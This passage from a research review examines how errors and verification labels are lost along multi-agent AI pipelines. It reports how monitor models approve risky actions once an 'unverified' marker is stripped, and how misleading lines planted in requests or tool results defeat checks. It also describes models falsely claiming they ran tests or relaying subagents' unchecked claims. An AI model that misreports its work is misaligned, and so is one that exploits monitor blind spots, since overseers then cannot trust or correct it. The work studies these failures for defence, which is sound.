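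| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

For the last two models, the figures are shares of sampled answers. For the others, they are the average probability that the model assigned to "approve".

Five monitors responded clearly to the marker: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Removing it raised their approval by 38 to 93 points. The verification gap was under six points for all 11 monitors. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when the note made no claim and 99% when the note made a claim and marked it unverified, so preserving the marker would not help a pipeline that relied on this monitor.

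Most of these models are small and old. The nine open-weight models have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2024, as does GPT-4o-mini. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, had the largest status-loss effect. Hu did not test any of the strongest current models as monitors.

Removing the marker also removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the status-loss effect reflects the loss of both a warning and a source. Hu separated the two in a follow-up with three models. When the claim was labeled only "requester-reported", Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the actions, compared with 5% with the marker and 60% without it. Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87%. Naming the source can therefore substitute for a verification status in some models but not others. An explicit warning reduced approval to 0% in all three.

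Hu also added authorisation claims to two sets of requests written by other researchers. Across nine open-weight models, an unsupported claim raised average approval from 16% to 30% on 754 harmful prompts and from 53% to 74% on 250 unsafe tool actions. These notes kept the words "A supervisor reports" when the marker was removed, and removing the marker alone raised approval by only 7 and 11 points respectively. The very large effects come from borderline actions, where the decision depends on authorisation, and from notes that lost both the marker and the source.

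### How a pipeline loses the label

Hu tested how often ordinary rewriting removes the status by having two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judge 60 summaries from five summarisers. Six to eight of the summaries presented the authorisation as fact, and five to seven of those came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Memory steps, which shorten a note for storage, did much worse. Across five models with 50 notes each, the share of notes that lost the status ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had not lost it in any of its 12 summaries, so the instruction to compress may matter more than the choice of model. No people labelled these outputs, but the two judges agreed on 93% of the memory notes. Searching for the word "unverified" would have overstated the loss, because some notes expressed the caveat in other words. Qwen2.5-7B deleted the word from 88%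 of its memory notes but lost its meaning in only 60%.

Hu then built a full pipeline, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the summariser, Qwen2.5-7B as the memory step and one of three monitors at the end. Hu ran it on the 40 risky actions and 16 safe requests, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved, after the pipeline | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused, after the pipeline |
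|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the marker, the monitors refused about half or more of the legitimate requests, and Qwen2.5-14B refused all of them. The marker made the monitors more cautious about everything but didn't help them distinguish risky requests from safe ones.

It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from false assurance. In the earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when the note made no claim, so its 57% after the pipeline could simply be because the notes no longer contained a warning. The other two monitors had approved only 24% and 30% without a claim, so something in the rewritten notes must have raised their approval. The authorisation claim was not always the cause, since 11 of the 15 notes on risky actions that lost their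 status had lost the claim too. Hu points out that the pipeline also changed the notes' length and tone. The comparison between experiments is rough, because Qwen2.5-7B approved 50% of the marked actions in one and 4% in the other.

In a control experiment, Hu replaced the summariser with Llama-3.1-8B. The wording about verification then survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but risky approval fell only from 53–58% to 43–48% with the two Qwen monitors. Hu attributes this to the better summariser often stating the authorisation first and leaving the caveat for the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." This is plausible, and when Hu restored a lost label, putting it next to the claim reduced approval more than putting it at the end. However, that test covered only four notes per monitor, because the others no longer contained the claim.

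### Can structure or a signature protect the status?

Hu tried an easy repair, telling six models acting as the monitor that authorisation counts only when somebody has verified it. This instruction eliminated the status-loss effect for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many requests whose authorisation had been verified.

Hu recommends storing the status as separate data attached to the claim, which the monitor reads directly. Hu did not build such a system, but did test whether a status stored in a structured format survives one summary. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the status in all 40 notes when it was written in ordinary prose, but in only 10% when it was a field in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, preserving 85% to 88% of the JSON statuses and 20% to 25% of the prose ones. The format alone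 doesn't protect a field that a model can rewrite, so a program has to copy the field from one stage to the next.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes this precaution. The system protects a user's requirements rather than a verification status, so the study tests Hu's proposal only indirectly. One agent reads the request and records each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation and a condition that a program can evaluate, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. A program then signs the list with a code computed from the list and a secret key. If anyone alters the list, the code no longer matches. After the other agents agree on a decision, the program checks it against every condition. If the decision violates one, the agents get one chance to repair it, and if the repair fails, the system refuses to act.

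The table compares this system with an ordinary structured handoff that nobody signs or checks. The figures are the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that violated a requirement.

| Situation | Handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Structured | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No attack | Signed | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Requirement altered in transit | Structured | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
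| Requirement altered in transit | Signed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading line added before extraction | Structured | 79.2% | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| Misleading line added before extraction | Signed | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

The zeros occur because the system is designed to reject any altered list. It also completed none of the tasks with an altered requirement. The signature was necessary. With Qwen3-8B, a checked but unsigned list still led to violations in 79.2% of these runs, because the program enforced the forged requirement.

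The signature could not protect against a list that was wrong before the program signed it. In the last pair of rows, Chen and colleagues added one line to the request, for example to withdraw a requirement. Every violation by the signed system in these runs came from such a list. Extraction errors also occurred without an attack. When they gave the Qwen3-8B system a correct list, the violations disappeared.

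A signed test report would have the same weakness. A signature on "I ran the refund tests, and they passed" could prove that B wrote the sentence and that C did not change it, but B could still have skipped the tests. Signing would protect a report from a careless summariser whether it was a true "not run" or a false "passed".

Chen and colleagues also compared the program with a language model that saw the same list and the same decision. In 61 runs with Qwen3-8B, the agents' first decision violated a requirement after an attacker had planted misleading text among the tool results. The program flagged 78.7% of these decisions and the language model flagged 59.0%. The program also raised far fewer false alarms on correct decisions, and it missed violations only where the extracted list was wrong. The comparison rests on one small model and one set of instructions for the checker, and a stronger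 checker might do better. The other two models made too few such errors for a useful comparison.

The effect of signing on correct completions varied by model. With Qwen3-8B, the signed system completed about as many tasks correctly as the structured one, although a loss of 14 points is within the uncertainty. It avoided violations mostly by refusing to act, which it did in about 40% of runs without an attack. With gpt-oss-20b, correct completions fell by 28.7 points, mainly because the agent failed to produce a usable list for eight of 36 tasks. Without an attack, the signed system also violated slightly more requirements than the structured one with both gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that difference was more than chance, but it gives little reason to sign requirements for a capable model unless someone might tamper with them.

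Further checks can inspect the list before signing, for instance by looking for sentences with words such as "must" that no extracted requirement covers. In a replay of the recorded runs, these checks blocked every violation caused by the added line. They also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of attack-free requests for the three models, though some of those refusals prevented real violations. Chen and colleagues took some of the checks' keywords from the attacks, so they describe the result as a best case.

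### What Anthropic reports about its models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. Three concern checks: the model called a software release healthy without enough verification, said it had tested work end to end when it had not, and reported a security issue from a test it did not run.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, describes the cases in more detail. Six minutes after the release, the model reported that everything was healthy, but it had looked at only one type of error, and the release had affected about a million requests. It later linked the release to an unrelated alert that had fired three and a half minutes before it. When the user questioned this, the model replied that it had relayed a subagent's claim without checking the times. In the end-to-end case,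 none of the model's four checks ran the program, which failed as soon as the user ran it. The security report came from a session in which the model had done nothing.

In all three cases the user exposed the problem, by questioning the report or running the program. An automated pipeline would need a later stage to do this. The commentary counts 16 cases in which Mythos 5 falsely claimed that work was done or verified, among 886 sessions of ordinary use at Anthropic. That is about one for every 55 sessions, far below the rate of false claims in OverclaimBench, though ordinary sessions include much easier work. Claude itself screened the sessions for problems, so the count leaves out any it missed.

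Other accounts are more encouraging. Digital Applied (2026), writing about the same card, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest coding summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions early users' positive reports of how well the model resists subagents' wrong conclusions. These reports are users' impressions, and Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 still acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without checking them.

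A pipeline's own prompts may also encourage false reports. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The model more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. If a company instructs B to end every report with "All required tests passed", B might therefore write that sentence regardless of what it did. The tester should look for such instructions before blaming the model.

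### A test with a false check

To test whether C or D would catch a false report, the company can adopt a rule that D may release the software only if the refund tests have passed on the current code. The right decision then depends on whether B ran the tests, so the tester can use software with no serious defects.

The tester runs B once, confirms that it runs the refund tests, and saves its report and log. The report includes the sentence "I ran the refund tests, and they passed." The tester then changes only the log, so that C and D see what they would see if B's claim were false.

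| What the log contains | What a later stage has to notice | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tests, run on the current code and passed | Nothing (clean run) | Release |
| No test command | The test is missing | Hold |
| A type check, but no refund tests | B made a narrower check than it reported | Hold |
| The refund tests, followed by a change to the code | The result is out of date | Hold |
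| The refund tests, with one failure | The result contradicts the report | Hold |

These variants resemble real cases. The type check corresponds to Mythos 5's "end-to-end" claim. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* describes a session in which the model cited a test run as verification even though the code had changed after the run. A stage that notices a missing command may still accept an outdated result, so the tester should report each variant separately.

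When the tester deletes a log entry, they need to renumber the remaining entries and give them plausible times, or C could catch the fault from a gap in the numbering. As in the coverage test, C has to be told that the log is complete, and neither C nor D should be able to redo B's work. Some runs should again omit the log, to show how often C and D distrust a report with no evidence attached.

To test relayed claims, the tester can move the fault one step earlier, so that a helper agent tells B that the refund tests passed when the helper's log contains no test. If B writes "The refund tests passed" without opening that log, it has presented the helper's unchecked claim as its own.

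A useful comparison is a program that searches the log for the test command, confirms that it ran after the last change to the code, and reads the result. Given the right command to look for, it would catch all four faulty variants. Its weakness, which Chen and colleagues' system shares, is that somebody has to decide which log entry would support the claim. That is easy for "I ran the refund tests" but harder for "I exercised the payment flow".

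The lost caveat needs its own runs, in which B truthfully reports that it has not run the refund tests. The tester counts how often C's summary retains this statement and how often D then holds the release. Suppose C retains it in 80% of runs, and D holds 90% of releases when the statement is there and 10% when it is not. The share of runs in which D holds the release is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%.$$

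The figure would rise to 82% if D always acted on the statement and to 90% if C always retained it, so C is the better stage to repair first. D's rate has to come from summaries that C wrote, because a caveat at the end of a paragraph may affect D less than the same words in a test note.

The tester should also include reports with a harmless caveat, such as "I have not run the spelling check" when company policy doesn't require a spelling check. The right decision in these cases is to release. If D holds these releases as well, it is reacting to the presence of a caveat, much as Hu's monitors refused safe requests that carried the marker.

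## Does an error become harder to catch as it moves down the chain?

An error can change form as it passes from stage to stage. Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar illustrate this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a report on Boeing. The first stage gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion, and three more stages build on the wrong figure.

| Stage | What the text now claims | What a checker needs |
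|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | The company's filing, to look up one number |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% in a year | The costs for both years, to redo the calculation |
| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions | The same, plus evidence about the cause |
| Reviewer | The analysis is well structured and soundly reasoned | All of this, plus a record of what the reviewer checked |

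Many pairs of numbers give a rise of 8.3%, so a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which costs produced it. The explanation then adds a cause that no cost figure can confirm, and in this example it explains a rise that never happened. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure is a fall of 4%. The Reviewer's approval adds confidence but no evidence, because the Reviewer doesn't have the filing and can only check whether the text is internally consistent.

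But the Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure, which anyone with the filing could look up. So how much harder the error becomes to catch depends on what each stage copies as well as what it calculates.

### Detection across four stages

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline with these four roles and ran it on 140 FinanceBench questions about companies' financial filings. Every stage used GPT-4o-mini, and each stage after the first received only the previous stage's text. A program altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

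Two checkers outside the pipeline then examined every stage's output. One, a GPT-4o judge, looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. The other was a numeric matcher, a program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Output examined | Judge | Matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
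| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

These rates show how easy the faults were to find, not whether the Analyst, Writer or Reviewer found them.

The judge's rate fell by 21 points, but the denominator is 346 at every stage, even though some of the altered numbers had dropped out of the text and so could not be caught and did not need to be. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 66% of the altered numbers were still in the Writer's output.

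The table allows a rough correction. The share of faults that both checkers caught equals the sum of their separate rates minus the share that at least one caught. For the Researcher's output this is 72.0 + 91.9 − 97.7 = 66.2%, so the judge caught 66.2/91.9, or 72%, of the faults that the matcher found. The same calculation gives 62% for the Reviewer's output. If the faults the matcher found were still in the text, the judge's detection rate on them fell by 10 points, not 21. Errors probably did become harder to catch, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

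The same problem affects the 82 faults (23.7%) that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected in the final output. Neither checker found them there, but some may no longer have been present.

The paper also doesn't report how often the judge flagged correct numbers. Without that rate, it's unclear whether the judge became worse at telling correct numbers from wrong ones or just less likely to flag numbers in polished prose. At least 30 faults escaped both checkers at one stage and were caught at a later one, so some of the judge's verdicts may have been luck. If each step permanently destroyed the evidence, as the paper's explanation assumes, those later catches shouldn't have happened.

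A better judge catches more errors, at least at the first stage. When four other models examined the Researcher's output, their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Singh and Pawar argue that detection has a structural ceiling, because a judge without the filing has no grounds to reject a plausible wrong number. That is a good argument, but the 36-point spread shows that the ceiling is not the same for every model. Singh and Pawar did not test Qwen at the last stage, but they estimate from the decline they had already measured that it would catch only 60% to 65% of faults there.

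### Timing or the power to correct?

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash in every stage and a numeric matcher for every check. They compared pipelines with no checks, one check after the last stage, and a check at each of the three handoffs.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered values that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
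| Reports with no surviving altered value | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered values corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude, "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." But the end check ran after the last agent had finished, so it could not change the report or lower the survival rate. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is therefore only variation between runs. The checks at the handoffs passed corrections to the next agent. The two checking conditions differ in when the checks ran, how many there were and whether they could correct errors, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

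It shows that early checks with corrections remove many faults, but not that a late check would fail. In the first experiment, the matcher found 67% of the faults in the Reviewer's output, so an end check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

The consistency scores need the same caution. Singh and Pawar report that checking every handoff lowered the score by 0.51 points compared with the end-check condition. But the end-check condition scored 0.28 points higher than no check at all, even though its check changed nothing, so over half of the apparent drop could be noise. Some of the drop is probably real, because in 87 cases the handoff check removed a wrong value and the next agent did not supply the right one, which left a gap in the report.

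In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison. They built a filter that reads every message between agents, splits it into separate claims, checks them, and blocks false ones until the sender corrects them. Without the filter, a planted falsehood stayed out of the final output in only 2.2% of runs. When the filter checked messages but couldn't block them, the figure was 3.1%, with almost five times as many tokens used. The full filter kept the falsehood out of the final output in 94% of runs in a wider evaluation. The falsehoods were simulated attacks, and not all of the systems were chains, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary errors in chains. Both versions of the filter checked messages at the same points, so timing can't explain the difference between them.

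A tester could use four conditions to separate the effect of a check's timing from the effect of its power to correct. In the release review, the company would place one check after either A or C, and the check would either only record the fault or return the work for correction. If returning the work after C removed as many faults as returning it after A, the main advantage of checking early would be that fewer stages would need to run again.

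### Three checks with the same blind spot

The checks at the three handoffs caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted faults. If they missed faults independently, the share that got past all three would be

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 10.6\%,$$

and at least one check would catch the other 89.4%. The measured figure is 76.9%, so 23.1% of faults got past every check, more than twice the prediction.

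Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% of faults that survived in the final report. This comparison makes the prediction look better than it is. Whether a fault survives is different from whether a check catches it. A fault can survive after a check catches it if the next agent ignores the correction, and it can disappear even if every check missed it.

The first check caught 261 of the 346 faults and missed 85. The second and third together caught only five of those 85, or 6%, whereas independent checks with the same rates would have caught about 48. This is probably because all three checks were the same program, so each would miss a number in a format the program couldn't match. Some of the 85 faults may also have disappeared from the text before the later checks ran, but in the pipeline without checks, only a few percent had disappeared by the second handoff.

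A different kind of check may add more. In the first experiment, the judge found faults in the Reviewer's output that the matcher had missed, which raised the combined detection rate from 67.1% to 76.3%, though it is unknown how many false alarms the judge added.

The third check's 10.7% is also misleading because the denominator is again all 346 faults, although only 24.6% of them were still in the Writer's output when that check ran.

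| Check | Caught, of all 346 faults | Faults still in the text | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column is approximate, because the program that looked for surviving faults could recognise them only as numbers. Even so, the second check did almost as well as the first on the faults that reached it. The third did worse, which fits the idea that prose is harder to check, but it was still useful. Singh and Pawar use the low figure to argue that nearly 90% of faults are unrecoverable by the third check, but most of the faults had already gone by then.

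They also conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. That is true of finding new faults but perhaps not of removing them. The first check flagged 75.4% of the faults, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output. That share fell by 46 points at the next step, after the second check, compared with 26 points at the same step without checks. The second check may have succeeded by repeating corrections that the Analyst had ignored. Alternatively, the Analyst may have quoted the wrong numbers to correct them. A run with only the first check would help settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

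The checks' false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar report one false positive in 266 interventions. But 266 is also the number of planted faults that at least one check caught, so the count seems to leave out correct numbers that the checks flagged elsewhere in the reports.

### Do errors grow, persist or fade?

Xie and colleagues also studied how an error spreads when nothing stops it. They added an outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. Two of their six systems were chains of four agents that ended with a reviewer. In one, all four agents adopted the error, and in the other, an average of 89.2% did. That average includes the first agent, which had the error in its own instructions. If the first agent always adopted the error, about 86% of the later agents did too.

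This is strong evidence that the error propagated in those two chains, but it doesn't show that it became harder to find. Xie and colleagues do argue that a system increasingly resists correction, which they call consensus inertia. Their evidence is that moving the intervention from step 2 to step 6 raised the amount of contaminated work before it from 1.0 to 3.9 rounds. But a later intervention will always have more contaminated work before it, so the result shows that a late correction has more to undo, not that it is less likely to succeed.

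Their mathematical model is also of limited use for sequential pipelines. It predicts that a small error will grow when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that one agent's error passes to the next, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents drop it, and $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the connections between agents feed back on themselves. Nothing feeds back in a one-way chain, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition can never hold. Yet the error reached nearly every agent in both chains. An error can ruin a sequential pipeline without growing at all, as long as each stage hands it on.

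Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors decreased along the chain. Their agents answered questions in turn, and each one saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, an error score between 0 and 1 fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected or weakened an error in 54.6% of these transitions and made one worse in 7.3%. Factual accuracy still fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and in 15.2% of the transitions agents deleted a claim or "corrected" something that was right.

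However, the fall in the error score may have little to do with catching errors. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third agents. The models therefore seem to have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first and Llama last, so the score may have fallen because Llama writes answers that score better. When one model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371, about a third as much. The experiment doesn't measure whether the remaining errors were harder to catch, so it doesn't contradict the decline that Singh and Pawar report.

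A model may also build on an error that it can recognise. An earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, examined wrong answers that models then justified with false claims. Shown those claims separately, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat identified 67%, 87% and 94% of them as false, respectively. This is a reason to give a checker individual claims instead of a finished argument.

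### Where to put a check

Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check at the first handoff, while *Sherlock* recommends starting with the last step. Across more than 100 workflows, planted faults did the most harm in the last step, followed by the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them.

The two recommendations are based on different measurements. Singh and Pawar planted faults only in the first stage, so their experiment could not measure the value of checking for errors that begin later. *Sherlock* measured how much harm a fault does at each position, not how easily a check finds it there.

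The choice depends largely on where errors begin. A check after the first stage can catch only that stage's errors, while a check at the end can catch errors from every stage. Suppose the first stage introduces a share $q$ of all errors, and take the matcher's detection rates of 91.9% on the Researcher's output and 67.1% on the Reviewer's. If every detected error is repaired, and the end check finds later errors as easily as early ones, the first check removes more errors only when

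$$0.919\,q > 0.671,$$

which means that the first stage has to introduce more than 73% of them.

Errors often begin early. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault often came before the step that human reviewers had labelled decisive. Their sample contains only failures, though, so it leaves out early errors that later agents repaired. In about a third of the runs, the problem was detected but the response never removed the error, which also suggests that a check must be able to correct errors as well as detect them.

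A check that uses many tokens doesn't have to run on every agent. Xie and colleagues compared two filters in one of their chains. One fully checked every uncertain claim, and the other did so only for agents that combine, summarise or decide. The first kept the planted falsehood out of about 98% of final outputs and used some 52,000 tokens per successful run, while the second kept it out of 95% and used 24,000.

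Simple rules take almost no compute, so they can run after every stage. The system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) does this for data tables. If a stage silently drops some rows, the table still looks valid, but a row count right after that stage shows the loss. If the next stage reduces the table to an average, the result no longer shows how many rows there were. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) describes a coding pipeline that checks the specification, plan and task list before any agent writes code, then runs tests at the end. Monitoring studies can help a team find out what went wrong, but they may not help it decide where to place checks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for example, uses 275 runs, covering ten types of fault and a no-fault control, to test whether a fault can be diagnosed from the record of a run.

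None of these experiments compares early and late checks with the same power to correct errors, so the best position for a check is unproven. The most defensible choice is to check a claim before a stage discards the information needed to check it, and to check the result again before anyone acts on it. In the release review, the company could compare A's severity ratings with the source files before C reduces the ratings to a count. It could then check D's decision against the original list of defects before the software goes out, because no earlier check can catch a mistake that D makes.

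## What does a later stage need in order to catch an inherited error?

In the release review, the tester changed "blocking" to "minor" in A's report, and B confirmed the list. The company could try to fix this by running B on a stronger model, adding a second reviewer, or giving B *source access*, the ability to consult the original files as well as A's report.

A later stage sometimes needs access to the source to catch an inherited error. Suppose the altered report is word for word what A would correctly write about another version of the software, in which the refund defect really is minor. A stage that sees only the report can't tell the two cases apart, however capable it is, just as B couldn't tell whether the claim of full coverage was true without the log. It needs something outside the report, such as file 23. Many faults do leave traces in the report, though, such as a rating that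 doesn't fit the description beside it, and a stronger model or a second reader might notice those. Experiments are needed to show how much each repair helps in practice.

### Returning the original problem

Bu and colleagues varied source access in their four-stage arithmetic pipeline by giving the original problem, which later stages normally don't see, to the one, two or three stages after the first. They kept everything else the same, including the fault in the first stage's output. They tested four open-weight models on the same 120 problems, with the models' reasoning modes off.

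| Model | Fault, no later stage has the problem | Fault, one stage has it | Fault, two stages | Fault, three stages | No fault, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 80.8% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

With the fault in place, access at all three later stages raised accuracy by 23 to 39 points. The smallest gain, Llama's, is weak evidence of recovery because the fault had not measurably lowered that model's accuracy. On the other three models, access restored much of the lost accuracy but still left it 23 to 27 points below the clean run. The researchers scored only the final answers, so these figures measure recovery but not detection.

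Giving the later stages access to the problem also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy when there was no fault. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, however, access helped only when the fault was present, raising accuracy from about 12% to 55%. Without the fault, accuracy was 85% whether or not the later stages had access.

Most of the benefit came from the first stage to get the problem back. On Qwen3-14B, giving the problem to that stage added 32.5 points, giving it to a second stage as well added another 6.7, and including a third changed no results. The first stage probably mattered most because it receives the faulty message directly and sets up the calculation. If it can write the right equations from the problem, later stages inherit a correct set-up and have less need of the problem. The extra text used about 60 tokens per problem, in a pipeline that used about 918. Bu and colleagues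 always started with the stage nearest the fault, so the experiment can't show whether giving the problem only to the last stage would have worked as well.

### Content or just more text?

Giving a stage the problem also makes its prompt longer, which might itself change how the model responds. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the number of words the same. Qwen3-14B solved 19% of problems when every word was blank, 38% when half were visible, and 60% when all were visible. Phi-4's accuracy was 18% with the fully blanked prompt and 58% with the readable one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer, so the later stages needed the problem's content and not just a longer prompt.

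Later stages also needed content that the fault had not touched. In another version, every stage saw the outputs of all earlier stages but not the original problem. This extra history raised Qwen3-14B's clean accuracy from 57% to 78%. With the fault, accuracy was about 22%, practically the same as without the history, because the history began with the faulty message.

A wrong message can mislead even a stage that has the original problem. When all three later stages had the problem, replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length raised Phi-4's accuracy from 58% to 82.5%, the same as in its clean run. The same change lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 60% to 41%, so discarding a suspect message isn't a safe general rule. The instructions may also have reduced accuracy, because the prompt still told these stages that they did not have the original problem, next to a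 line that supplied it.

Access to the original problem didn't always work, either. In one of six non-mathematical task types, finding a position on a grid, Qwen3-14B scored 100% without the fault and 2.5% with it. Giving all later stages the original problem raised the score with the fault to only 22.5%. The same fault did almost no harm on true-or-false questions, partly because a wrong intermediate step has a limited effect when there are only two possible answers.

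Bu and colleagues treat only two comparisons as confirmatory: access at none versus all of the later stages, and blanked versus readable text. They chose the analysis after seeing the accuracy figures for each level of access, which gives weaker protection than planning it in advance. The other results therefore deserve more caution, but this matters little for the two confirmatory comparisons. On the three models that the fault harmed, accuracy in those comparisons differed by at least 45 problems out of 120, while repeated runs differed by at most four.

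### A second reviewer

A review loop helped in *MAS-FIRE*, but that comparison did not vary what the reviewer could see. Bu and colleagues added an inspector to the faulted pipeline and tested the inspector with and without access to the original problem.

| Model | No inspector | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem | Effect of the inspector without the problem on a clean run |
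|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | +2.5 points |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | −19.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | −13.3 points |

On the two Qwen models, the pipeline with the uninformed inspector got the same problems right as the pipeline with no inspector. This would make sense if the inspector could only check whether the message was consistent with itself, because it would then have no grounds for preferring a different answer. If it revises anyway, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one, which would explain the losses on clean runs with Phi-4 and Llama. A company that adds such an inspector as a precaution could make a working pipeline worse.

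The informed inspector's column may overstate the value of giving the inspector access to the problem, because the result labels suggest that the other later stages received it too. If so, the right baseline is the pipeline with access at all three later stages and no inspector. Against that baseline, the inspector still added 20 to 22 points on three models and 5 on Llama, so a second reviewer can be well worth having when it has the evidence.

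Graders of agents' work also depend on the evidence they can see. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) tested one automatic grader that saw a record of the agent's actions but not the finished product. Its errors were concentrated on criteria that depended on how the product turned out.

But a reviewer can have the evidence and ignore it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, dossiers of evidence about changes to computer networks. Six dossiers were correct, and 24 had been altered to contain one visible defect each, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 30. Wang and colleagues also found that 72% of their failed agent runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in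 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Even a reviewer that reads the source can reject good work. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports and has a verifier work out each value again from the cited pages. When the system excluded values that the verifier did not reproduce, 53% of the values dropped after a negative reading were correct. When the system instead gave the verifier's reading to another agent as information, not as a veto, it dropped roughly half as many values and corrected slightly more wrong ones. In the release review, B should likewise be able to dispute a rating and cite the relevant lines of file 23 without automatically changing the rating.

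### Another route to the evidence, or another model?

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the model with changing how evidence passes between agents. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including shopping and administration on simulated websites, software repair and office work. The main experiment used three ways of connecting the agents.

- In the *sequential* workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a final decision-maker.
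- The *flat* workflow has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence straight to the decision-maker.
- In the *hierarchical* workflow, a supervisor delegates the task, receives the worker's evidence, and both checks it and decides.

The researchers dropped, delayed or altered messages between the agents. Across these faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

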